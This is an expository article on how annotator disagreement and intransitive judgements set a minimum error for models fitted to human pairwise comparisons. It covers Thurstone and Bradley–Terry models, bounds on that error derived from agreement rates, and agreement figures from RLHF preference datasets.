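# Annotator disagreement and intransitive judgements as sources of error in human pairwise comparison data

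## Pairwise comparisons, the models fitted to them, and held-out error

A pairwise comparison is one person's judgement of which of two items is better on a stated criterion. Researchers collect these judgements, often thousands of them, and fit a model that ranks the items or predicts comparisons that nobody has made. To test the model, they hold out some judgements and count how many it predicts wrongly. With human data, even the best model gets some wrong, because two people who see the same pair often choose differently, and one person may choose differently on another day. Some sets of choices also form a cycle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, which a model that gives each item a single number cannot reproduce. How much error each of these makes unavoidable depends on what researchers record, which model they fit and what they count as a mistake.

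### The comparison record

A complete record of a comparison holds the two items, the criterion, the annotator (the person who answers) and the answer. For studies of image quality, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, recommend a table with one row per answer and columns for the observer, the session, the scene, the two conditions and the selection. Their example comes from a study of tone mapping, the conversion of high-contrast video for ordinary screens. In the first row, observer 1 in session 1 picks the first of two conversion methods on a scene named Window. Much of the later analysis depends on the observer and session columns. Without them, it is still possible to compute a ranking, but not to tell whether two conflicting answers came from two people or from one person on two days.

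The criterion can be as narrow as "which weight is heavier" or as loose as "which response would you rather receive". Annotators can interpret a loose criterion in different ways. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Annotators given the same written instruction may therefore be answering different questions.

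Many studies allow more than two answers. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared two responses to a query on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ties can make up a large share of such data. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of language-model responses with four annotations each. After a length filter, 26.32% of the remaining annotations were ties, and the experiments dropped them. Other analysts count a tie as half a win for each item, or add a threshold to the model so that small differences produce ties. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise against offering a tie option because it complicates the modelling. Dropping ties probably removes mostly close pairs, which makes the remaining answers easier to predict.

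The theory dates from 1927, when the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone applied it in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* to grey values, lifted weights, handwriting specimens, children's drawings and English compositions. Examiners still use comparisons to grade student essays, and researchers in machine translation have long used them to judge which of two translations is better. Cattelan's 2012 review, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, lists applications to soft drinks, unpleasant sounds, scientific journals and the risk of wire failure in aircraft. The largest recent use is in training language models. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then tune the language model to produce responses that the reward model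 scores highly.

Comparisons have an advantage over ratings because they don't need a scale. Annotators can use a rating scale differently from each other and from one day to the next, so one annotator's 7 may be another's 5. However, comparisons have no zero point. Cattelan notes that two people can give identical sets of answers even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

### Two models that turn answers into scores

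The two standard models give each item a score and convert the difference between two scores into a probability. Cattelan writes their common form as

P(i beats j) = F(μᵢ − μⱼ),

where μᵢ is the score of item i and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the scores are equal. With the normal cumulative distribution as F, the formula is Thurstone's model. With the logistic function, it is the Bradley–Terry model.

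Thurstone began with a single observer who may judge the same pair differently on different occasions. The impression a handwriting specimen makes on him fluctuates, and he picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at the time. If the impressions of each item i are independent and normally distributed around its score μᵢ, with the same standard deviation σ for every item, then the difference between the impressions of i and j has mean μᵢ − μⱼ and standard deviation σ√2. The probability that i wins is therefore Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/(σ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

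In Cattelan's running example, 186 of 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics preferred a semester in London to one in Paris, 91 preferred Paris and 26 had no preference. Fitted to all 15 pairs among six universities, with ties split evenly and σ√2 set to 1, Thurstone's model gives London a score of 0.982 and Paris 0.561. The predicted probability that a student prefers London to Paris is Φ(0.982 − 0.561) = Φ(0.421), or 66%. The observed share, counting half of the ties for London, is 199 out of 303, also 66%.

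Going from one observer to 303 students requires an extra assumption. Thurstone thought it reasonable to treat a group in which each person judges once like one person who judges many times, provided that the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Current practice still treats the two alike. In the version that Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk use, a single σ covers both the differences between observers and the changes within each observer, so the fitted scores do not show which of the two produced the conflicting answers.

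R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published their model in 1952. In the original form, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives in *Bradley-Terry model*, each item has a positive strength π and item i wins with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). Taking the score to be the logarithm of the strength turns this into the logistic formula

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(μᵢ − μⱼ))).

A score difference of 1 means one item is about 2.72 times as strong as the other, so its chance of winning is 2.72/3.72, or 73%. The model also has a derivation like Thurstone's. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give each annotator a private utility for every response and add random noise with a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve). The difference between two such noise terms follows a logistic distribution, so the Bradley–Terry formula holds for each annotator.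 Averaging these probabilities over annotators with different utilities does not necessarily give another Bradley–Terry model.

The two curves are close. The table gives Thurstone's scale in Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's unit, where a difference of 1 corresponds to 75%.

| Score difference | Higher score wins, Bradley–Terry | Higher score wins, Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 75% |
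| 2 | 88% | 91% |
| 3 | 95% | 98% |

Both models thus give a positive probability to answers that go against the scores. If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and two items' scores differ by 1, then 27% of the answers will favour the lower-scored item, and a test set in which none did would be evidence against the model. Fitting the models also requires disagreement. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the scores that make the observed answers most probable. When all 30 observers prefer one image to another, that comparison on its own pushes the estimated difference between their scores towards infinity, because no finite difference makes a unanimous result certain.

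In the university study, every item has its own free parameter. A reward model instead computes the score from the text of the prompt and the response, usually with a neural network, so it can score a response that no annotator has seen. The probability still depends only on the difference between two scores, so any such model is a single-score model, whatever the size of its network.

### Counting mistakes

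Held-out error is the share of a model's predictions that are wrong on comparisons not used to fit it. The model predicts that the annotator will choose the item with the higher score, so this measure does not reflect how confident the model was. Log loss, which does take confidence into account, is the average of −ln q over the held-out comparisons, where q is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice.

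Two models can have the same held-out error but very different log loss, as the pair with a score difference of 1 shows. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer A and the first model assigns A exactly that probability. Its log loss is 0.31 on each answer for A and 1.31 on each answer for B. The average is about 0.58 even though the probability is exactly right, compared with 0.69 for a model that always assigns one half. A second model assigns A a probability of 99%. Both models predict A every time, so both have a held-out error of 27%, the lowest possible for this pair. But the second model's average log loss is about 1.25, much worse than that of the model that always assigns one half.

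Held-out error depends on what researchers hold out as well as how they score it. Suppose five annotators judged a pair and one of the five answers goes into the test set. The other four stay in the training data, so a lookup table that memorises the majority answer for each pair can do well without learning what makes an item good. If all five answers go into the test set, the lookup table is useless and the model has to work from the items themselves. For response data, the stricter practice is to hold out whole prompts. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) placed 10% of prompts in the test set where the dataset had no official split, so that no prompt appeared in both the training and test sets. In MultiPref, where 10,461 pairs share 5,323 prompts, a random split by pair can easily put the same prompt in both. Holding out whole prompts makes the test harder for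 the model but doesn't change how much the annotators disagree on a given set of pairs.

The prediction target can also differ: it may be one annotator's answer or a panel majority label, the answer that most of a fixed group gave. If 70% of a large pool prefer A in a given pair, a model that predicts A will be wrong on 30% of single answers but on only 21.6% of majority labels from three randomly drawn annotators, because a majority for B is less likely than a single vote for B. *ResponseRank* trains its reward models on one randomly chosen annotation per pair, to imitate ordinary data collection, but tests them on majority-vote labels.

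Selecting which comparisons to include has a similar effect. Error rates on a selected set are not comparable with error rates on everything the annotators answered. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had three to five annotators for each pair of responses and excluded pairs on which even the three closest annotations differed by more than 2 points. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave its models only comparisons that the participant had marked "much better".

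### Three reasons for held-out error

A model can miss a held-out answer because it had too little data, because it has the wrong form, or because the answers vary. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, separate the three with the help of three predictors. The first, f*, makes the best possible prediction for each case, given the true probabilities. The second, h*, is the best that the chosen type of model can do. The third, ĥ, is the one that the learning procedure actually produced from the data at hand. If R is the expected error of each, then

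R(ĥ) = R(f*) + [R(h*) − R(f*)] + [R(ĥ) − R(h*)].

The first term comes from variation in the answers, the second from the form of the model, and the third from limited data. For pairwise comparisons, the predictor f* can choose the likelier winner of each pair separately, without following a ranking, and R(f*) is the error floor.

More data shrinks the third term only if it is the right kind of data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which every training example comes from one region, the question concerns another, and a hidden fact governs the labels only in the second. Only an example from the second region helps, and one is enough. A comparison dataset can have the same gap. If annotators have only compared recipes, a million more recipe comparisons may reveal nothing about whether they prefer cautious medical advice.

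A more flexible model shrinks the second term, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the term nearly vanishes for large neural networks because they can represent almost any function. This holds for a network that takes in both items and outputs a probability, but not for a reward model, which compares items only through one score for each. Dong and colleagues make the point in terms of log loss. They measure how far a reward model's loss exceeds the lowest loss available to a predictor given the exact share of annotators favouring each response, and split this excess into two parts. One part comes from response features that the network discards, the other from preferences that no single score can fit. A richer network reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it separates responses that a coarser network would treat as identical. Their formula takes the true shares as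 given, so it has no separate term for the shortage of data.

With real data, it is hard to separate error caused by the model's form from error caused by the sample. Among the Vienna students, 144 preferred St. Gallen to Barcelona and 134 preferred Barcelona, yet Thurstone's model gives Barcelona the higher score, 0.333 against 0.325, because each score has to fit five comparisons at once. A table with a separate entry for each pair would give St. Gallen the higher predicted share. It might still predict the next 300 students' choices no better, since chance alone often produces a margin of 10 in 278 answers. The disagreement between the model and the count could therefore come from either source.

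The first term is what researchers usually mean by noise, the variation in the answers that the predictor's information cannot account for. Its size depends on that information. If half of the annotators in a pool always prefer the shorter response and the other half always prefer the longer one, a predictor that receives only the two responses will be wrong half the time. A predictor that also receives the annotator's identity and enough of that person's past answers need never be wrong, even though the annotators behave the same way in both cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added, and they conclude that the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the setting.

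Extra information lowers the noise on average, but it can raise it in a particular case. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, gives the example of a property whose predicted chance of sale is close to zero but moves towards one half once it is known to be a Park Avenue penthouse. Similarly, knowing who the annotator is can turn a confident prediction into a toss-up if that person has no settled view.

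An answer that is noise in this sense can still reflect a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for responses with no preference behind them, and they treat a person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts as having a weak but real preference. For a predictor without information about the context, the other 25% of that person's answers are still noise, and they add to its error exactly as careless clicks would.

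## Why disagreement on the same pair sets a minimum error

Suppose two annotators judge the same held-out pair, and one picks A while the other picks B. Whichever item a model predicts, it gets one of the two judgements wrong. If five annotators judge the pair and four pick A, the model's best prediction is A, which is still wrong for one judgement in five. More training data doesn't help, because the model receives the same two items each time and has no information about which annotator will dissent.

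The same reasoning works with probabilities in place of counts. Let p, the pair's choice probability, be the probability that an annotator drawn at random from the pool prefers A. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on matching automatic raters to the spread of human preferences, treats p as the average of the annotators' personal probabilities of preferring A. This average is the share who prefer A if all annotators have fixed views, and each person's own probability if they all waver equally. In both cases, a model that predicts A is wrong with probability 1 − p.

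The best prediction is therefore the likelier answer, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), the smaller of the two. Averaging over the pairs in the test set gives

error floor = average of min(p, 1 − p).

Statisticians call this quantity the Bayes error. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the lowest error that any classifier can achieve. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996) prove this in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* by considering each case separately. Predicting the less likely answer on a pair adds |2p − 1| to the error there, so on a pair that splits 70 to 30 the error rises from 30% to 70%. Guessing at random doesn't help either. A predictor that picks A with probability q is wrong with probability q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is linear in q and therefore lowest at q = 0 or q = 1.

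This is the minimum for an unrestricted predictor, one that follows no ranking. A single-score model's own minimum may be higher.

The floor also depends on which pairs are in the test set. Devroye and colleagues consider a student who studies x hours a week and passes a course with probability x/(c + x), where c is a constant. If every student studies exactly c hours, each has a 50% chance of passing, and the floor is 50%. If study time is spread evenly between 0 and 4c hours, the floor drops to 30.6%. The same formula gives the probability that an item of strength x beats an item of strength c in the Bradley–Terry model. So two test sets that follow the same Bradley–Terry model can have very different floors if one contains more close pairs.

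*Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness* (2019) asked people which of two chains of linked concepts was more natural. A model that always predicted the majority preference for each pair would have matched 70.1% of the answers. The minimum error for that dataset is therefore about 29.9%, if the share of people who chose each chain is close to the true probability of choosing it.

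### From the agreement rate to the floor

Few datasets include a choice probability for every pair. Researchers more often report an agreement rate a, the probability that two annotators give the same answer on the same pair. This rate limits the minimum error to a range but doesn't determine it exactly.

On a pair with choice probability p, two annotators both pick A with probability p² and both pick B with probability (1 − p)². The agreement rate is the average of p² + (1 − p)² over all pairs. The algebra is easier with the margin m = 2p − 1, which is 1 if everyone prefers A, 0 if the pool splits evenly and −1 if everyone prefers B. Substituting p = (1 + m)/2 gives

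a = (1 + average of m²)/2

error floor = (1 − average of |m|)/2.

The agreement rate a gives the average squared margin, 2a − 1, but the minimum error depends on the average absolute margin.

Every margin m lies between −1 and 1, so m² is at most |m|. Since the average of m² is 2a − 1, the average of |m| is at least 2a − 1, and the floor is at most (1 − (2a − 1))/2 = 1 − a. The floor equals 1 − a only if every margin is 0, 1 or −1, meaning that annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair.

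The lower end follows from the fact that a variance can't be negative. The variance of |m| across pairs is the average of m² minus the square of the average of |m|, so the average of |m| is at most √(2a − 1). The floor is equal to its lower bound only if |m| is the same on every pair, so that all pairs are equally contested. Together,

(1 − √(2a − 1))/2 ≤ error floor ≤ 1 − a.

When the agreement rate a is 73%, the minimum error is between (1 − √(2a − 1))/2, or about 16.1%, and 1 − a, or 27%. The minimum is 16.1% if every pair splits about 84 to 16, and 27% if annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. The best possible model is therefore right 84% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second, although the agreement rate is the same. With an agreement rate of 63%, the range is 24.5% to 37%.

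Devroye and colleagues point out that every value between the two ends is possible, so narrowing the range requires knowing how the margins vary from pair to pair, as well as the agreement rate. In the Bradley–Terry version of their student example, with strengths spread evenly from 0 to 4c, two annotators would agree 59.5% of the time. The formula then gives a range of 28.2% to 40.5%, and the minimum error is 30.6%, close to the lower end. It would be closer to the upper end in a dataset with many unanimous pairs and many evenly split ones.

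These inequalities come from *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967), a study of a rule that labels a new case by copying the label of the most similar known case. With unlimited data, the most similar case is practically identical to the new one, so the rule amounts to predicting one annotator's answer by copying another's, which is wrong with probability 2p(1 − p). Cover and Hart showed that the rule errs at most twice as often as the best possible one, which means the annotators' disagreement rate is at most twice the error floor.

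The derivation doesn't depend on why annotators disagree. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous forced choices on a pair reveal only its margin, not the source of the disagreement. An even split may come from two camps with fixed opposite views or from a pool in which everyone is undecided. The minimum error is 50% in both cases, as long as the predictor has no information about the annotator.

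### The floor for log loss

Log loss has a minimum of its own. If a model assigns probability q to A, its expected loss on the pair is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = p. The loss that remains is the entropy of the answer,

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The log-loss floor is the average of H(p) over pairs. A coin flip contributes 0.69 and a unanimous pair contributes nothing.

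The agreement rate limits this floor too, but the two extreme datasets change places. Written in terms of the margin, the entropy is

ln 2 − (m²/2 + m⁴/12 + m⁶/30 + …),

which is a concave function of m². For a given average of m², the average entropy is therefore highest when all pairs have the same size of margin and lowest when each pair is either unanimous or a coin flip. The log-loss floor lies between 2(1 − a) ln 2 and H((1 + √(2a − 1))/2). Devroye and colleagues give bounds that are simpler to compute but wider, which in this notation are −ln a and ln 2 − (2a − 1)/2. At 73% agreement theirs run from 0.31 to 0.46, and the exact range is 0.37 to 0.44.

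| Agreement rate | Error floor | Best possible accuracy | Log-loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 34.2% to 45% | 55% to 65.8% | 0.62 to 0.64 |
| 63% | 24.5% to 37% | 63% to 75.5% | 0.51 to 0.56 |
| 73% | 16.1% to 27% | 73% to 83.9% | 0.37 to 0.44 |
| 80% | 11.3% to 20% | 80% to 88.7% | 0.28 to 0.35 |
| 90% | 5.3% to 10% | 90% to 94.7% | 0.14 to 0.21 |

When two datasets both have 73% agreement, which one is harder to predict can depend on the measure. If every pair splits 84 to 16, the minimum error is 16.1% and the minimum log-loss is 0.44. If annotators are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, the minimum error is higher, at 27%, but the minimum log-loss is lower, at 0.37. The log-loss is lower because a model can predict the unanimous pairs with certainty, whereas every pair in the first dataset leaves some uncertainty.

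### Why the agreement rate is not a ceiling

Researchers have often treated the agreement rate as the highest accuracy a model can reach. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, collected six published statements of this view, including one that describes average agreement as "upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". Neither they nor a professional search service could find a source that established this limit.

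The bounds above imply that the error floor is at most 1 − a, so the best possible accuracy is at least the agreement rate, a. It equals a only if annotators are unanimous or evenly split on every pair.

A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose every pair splits 84 to 16. A model that always predicts the more popular item matches a randomly chosen annotator 84% of the time. Two annotators match on only 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of pairs, because each gives the rarer answer 16% of the time. The model matches more often because it never gives the rarer answer, not because it uses information about the items that the annotators lack. If it instead picked each item with the probability that annotators do, it would match them as often as they match each other.

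Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this by simulating a yes-or-no labelling task. Two simulated annotators drew their labels at random, with the probability of a yes given by the same logistic function of one variable. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training cases and all 100 test cases, and the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the training labels. Over 100 runs, the annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.16 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, while the model's agreement with the annotators averaged about 0.35.

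These results fit the formulas above. Both labels are equally common in the simulation, so kappa is twice the matching rate minus one. The two annotators therefore matched on about 58% of cases, and the model matched an annotator on about 67%. With 58% agreement, the highest accuracy any model could reach is 70%.

In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues gave the annotators different thresholds, varied how consistent their answers were, and hid from the model a variable that the annotators used. The model exceeded human agreement in 46 of 54 settings. Its lead grew as the annotators' thresholds moved apart, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other. In seven of the eight settings where it fell short, the researchers had it draw its answers at random from its predicted probabilities. In the eighth, the annotators were highly consistent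 and the hidden variable had its largest weight. So a model can fall short of human agreement if it lacks information that people use, and the bounds do not rule this out.

Evidence from real systems supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Boguslav and Cohen found 20 language-processing systems, in six papers, that scored higher than the agreement between annotators, with a median score of 0.836 against a median agreement of 0.75. However, they kept only papers that reported such a result, so their findings show that it happens but not how often. Most of the papers scored the system with F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. Agreement measured on another scale isn't strictly comparable with F1, although Boguslav and Cohen argue that kappa and F1 coincide in tasks where chance agreement is close to zero.

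Richie and colleagues suggest several reasons why the belief has lasted. Most past models lacked much of the information annotators used and did fall short of the agreement rate. Agreement and model performance also tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.48 in the paper's first simulation. In the table, both ends of the accuracy range also rise with agreement. A low agreement rate is therefore a reason to expect low accuracy, even though it isn't a limit. Treating it as one can be expensive. Richie and colleagues describe how Hill and colleagues paid for a new set of word-similarity judgements in 2015 because models had reached the agreement rate on the existing sets, although models may still have had room to improve on them.

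The two quantities are easy to confuse. The ConceptNet paper describes the level of agreement as a "performance upper bound", but its 70.1% is the accuracy of predicting the majority, which is the right quantity for an upper bound. By the inequalities above, two of its participants would agree between 58% and 70% of the time.

Majority labels can widen the gap between annotator agreement and the best accuracy a model can reach. If every pair splits 84 to 16, a panel of three random annotators produces a majority for the less popular item only about 7% of the time. A model could therefore score 93% against the panel's majority labels, even though individual annotators agree with each other on only 73% of pairs. On evenly split pairs, the majority is equally likely to favor either item however many people vote, so the best score on the dataset of unanimous and evenly split pairs is still 73%.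 *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured the effect of voting in real text-coding data with three human coders. Replacing the individual coders' labels with their majority label raised the language models' agreement with the human labels by an average of 0.08 in Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Taking a majority across the models instead raised it by 0.07.

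Some questions have a correct answer, such as which of two weights is heavier, and agreement then limits the annotators' accuracy more than the model's. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses agreement to derive an upper bound on annotators' average accuracy against an unobserved true label. The margins give a similar bound. Whichever item is better, the share of annotators who pick it is at most the larger of p and 1 − p, so their average accuracy can't exceed one minus the error floor. With 73% agreement, their average accuracy is at most 84%. A perfect weighing machine would be right about every pair but would still differ from at least 16% of the annotators' answers. If most people misjudged some of the pairs, the machine would have a higher held-out error than a model that had learned to predict their mistakes.

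### When the bounds hold

Calculating the minimum error from the agreement rate assumes that the two answers on a pair are independent draws from the same stable pool. Suppose the true agreement rate is 63%, but the second annotator copies the first one time in five. Measured agreement rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.63, or 70.4%. The formula then gives a minimum error of 18% to 30%, when the correct range is 24.5% to 37%. Recruiting both annotators for each pair from the same like-minded group has a similar effect.

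The formula 2p(1 − p) also requires a large pool. With n people who all have fixed views, two different people disagree n/(n − 1) times as often as it implies. The difference is about 2% for 50 people, but two people who disagree on every pair have an agreement rate of zero, while the formula implies 50%. In a large pool, the true agreement rate is never below 50% because the average of m² can't be negative. A measured rate well below that on two-option answers is a sign of a small pool, a small sample or answers that are not independent.

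The floor also applies only to a predictor that doesn't know who is answering. Any hint of the annotator's identity, such as a country or a time of day, can lower the floor. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) therefore ties any such limit to a particular population of annotators, set of instructions, context and list of possible labels. Changing the instructions can change p, and with it the floor.

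If the test annotators come from a different pool, the agreement rate among the training annotators is a poor guide to the error on the test set. Suppose 70% of the training annotators prefer A on some pair but only 40% of the test annotators do. A model that has learned the training pool's preferences perfectly will predict A and be wrong 60% of the time, although the minimum error for the test pool is 40%. The mismatch can also make the error lower. If the crowdworkers who supply the training answers split 70 to 30 on a pair and the experts who supply the test answers split 95 to 5 in the same direction, the model's error is 5%, rather than the 30% expected from the crowdworkers' answers.

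The floor is an expected value, so a model's error can fall below it by chance on a small test set. With 1,000 held-out pairs, one answer each, and a true floor of 16%, the error of the best possible model has a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, so a result of 14% would not be remarkable. An error far below the floor needs another explanation. Ishida and colleagues mention overfitting to the test set, which can happen when researchers use test scores to choose among many models. Inoshita treats such a result as a warning that the estimated floor is too high, that test answers have leaked into the training data, or that the floor and the model's error refer to different targets.

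## How often annotators disagree in human comparison datasets, and why

When two annotators must choose between two machine-written texts, they typically agree on two thirds to three quarters of pairs. By the bounds above, the error floor is then between 15% and 33%. Published agreement rates aren't always comparable, because some come from two people in the same group, others come from a researcher and a crowdworker, and some studies count "about the same" as a third answer.

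### Agreement when annotators pick a winner

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors to compare summaries of Reddit posts. They gave the contractors feedback on practice comparisons and dismissed the weakest performers. The contractors marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the researchers measured agreement only by which summary each person preferred, leaving out comparisons on which someone was indifferent. Two contractors agreed 72% of the time, which implies an error floor between 16.8% and 28%.

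Contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. This is odd because, if answers are independent, the agreement between two groups on the same pairs can't exceed the higher of the two within-group rates. The between-group rate is the average of (1 + m₁m₂)/2, where m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' margins on a pair. The most likely explanations are sampling error, since the researchers' 73% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and differences in the pairs that each rate covers.

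*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the data behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs. These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired without a screening test and whose labels it kept out of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening evidently didn't raise agreement, though the test was designed to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. If the rates are for comparisons with only two possible answers, the error floor is between 16.4% and 27.4% for the first group and between 13.1% and 22.7% for the second.

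The lowest well-known agreement rate comes from Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. On a sample of 320 comparisons, Anthropic researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. Because this rate compares two different groups, only the upper bound applies. Predicting a crowdworker's choice from a researcher's is wrong about 37% of the time, so the best possible predictor of crowdworkers is wrong at most that often. Its error rate could be far lower, since the crowdworkers might be unanimous on every pair, with all the disagreement among the researchers.

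More recent data on music show similar disagreement. In *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026), 31 annotators compared pieces of AI-generated music. Three people then judged 500 of the pairs again. Agreement with the original answers was 75.2% on musicality and 75.0% on how well the music matched the prompt. If these are averages over single annotators, the best possible model would be right about musicality on 75% to 85% of pairs. Even models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro struggle to exceed 80% agreement with human preferences, which Ma and colleagues see as a large capability gap. But on pairs like these, a model at 80% could gain at most about 5 points.

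All four studies also trained reward models. The published figures for the summaries and the InstructGPT data are enough to compare a model's error with the floor.

| Source | Items compared | Agreement | Error floor | Reward model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries from a smaller model | 68.6% | 19.5% to 31.4% | 29.2% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries from a larger model | 70.8% | 17.8% to 29.2% | 30.3% |
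| Stiennon and colleagues | News summaries | 66.9% | 20.9% to 33.1% | 33.5% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Responses to instructions | 72.6% | 16.4% to 27.4% | 27.6% |

In all four rows, the reward model matches annotators about as often as annotators match each other. That alone doesn't show that the models have reached their limit, because a model can match annotators more often than they match each other.

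For the summary pairs in the first row that had enough annotators, the majority of at least three other contractors predicted a contractor's answer 74.4% of the time. The floor on those pairs is therefore at most 25.6%, which is 3.6 points below the reward model's error. Both figures have standard errors of about 2 points, so the gap could be due to chance. However, the models were still improving with scale. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training comparisons added about 1.1 points of accuracy, and doubling the model size added about 1.8.

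### Ties as a third answer

A tie option lowers measured agreement even if everyone's preferences stay the same, because "A is better" and "about the same" then count as different answers. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), two of 33 computer science students judged each of 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, choosing A, B or none. The students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs and named opposite winners on 19%. On the remaining 22%, one student had a preference and the other had none.

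Since 20% of all answers were "none", both students must have answered "none" on about 9% of pairs. They named the same winner on 50% of pairs and opposite winners on 19%, so they agreed about 72% of the time when both picked a winner. Only this binary rate, not the 59% that includes shared "none" answers, can go into the floor formula, where it gives a range of 16.8% to 28%. It is also well above the 63% that Anthropic measured. Part of the difference may come from the annotators, since Anthropic compared researchers with crowdworkers, and part from leaving out the pairs on which a student saw no difference.

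The same caution applies to MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair on a five-point scale. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed the dataset and found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items. The analysis distinguishes three answers (A, B and tie), so this figure includes items where one expert slightly preferred A and the other called a tie. In the version of MultiPref that *ResponseRank* used, about 26% of answers were ties. If the experts called ties independently at that rate, exactly one of them would call a tie on 39% of items. They would then pick opposite winners on only about 11% of items, and the binary agreement rate would be 79%. The true rate is probably lower, because ties tend to cluster on the same items, so opposite winners would account for more of the 50.1%.

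Other published figures count contested pairs rather than disagreeing annotators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, counted pairs on which annotators disagreed about the better response and at least one had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs in which three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5. Such shares rise with the number of annotators per pair. If 90% of a pool prefers A, two annotators disagree 18% of the time, and four are not unanimous 34% of the time.

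Zhang and colleagues also report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The weighting penalises large disagreements more than small ones. These values can't be used in the floor formula, which needs agreement that hasn't been corrected for chance.

Jha avoided having to break ties by looking only at the 2,885 MultiPref items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts' answer differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these items, and the two groups named opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha calls the 9.2% a lower limit, because items on which both groups are unanimous are probably easier than the rest. He also reports a figure of 2.5% when every split group counts as a tie, apparently because the same 265 or so comparisons are then divided by all 10,461 pairs in MultiPref instead of by 2,885. Under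 the other tie-breaking rules, the share of opposite winners ranges from 9.4% to 29.8%.

It is tempting to read the 9.2% as a difference between what experts and crowdworkers like. But four people from a single pool can also produce it. Leaving ties aside, suppose a share p of the pool prefers A, and divide four random annotators into two groups of two. When both groups are unanimous, they name opposite winners with probability

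2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)².

If every pair splits 80 to 20, the expected reversal rate is 11%, slightly more than Jha found. The reversals are therefore compatible with expertise mattering, but they don't prove it.

The results from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, are similar. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) collected about 3,000 votes on six language models' answers from 58 voters, mostly graduate students. Jha examined 246 comparisons on which the benchmark's creators were unanimous and the recruited experts were too. The two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of these comparisons and gave different answers, counting ties, on 30.5%.

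### What annotators disagree about

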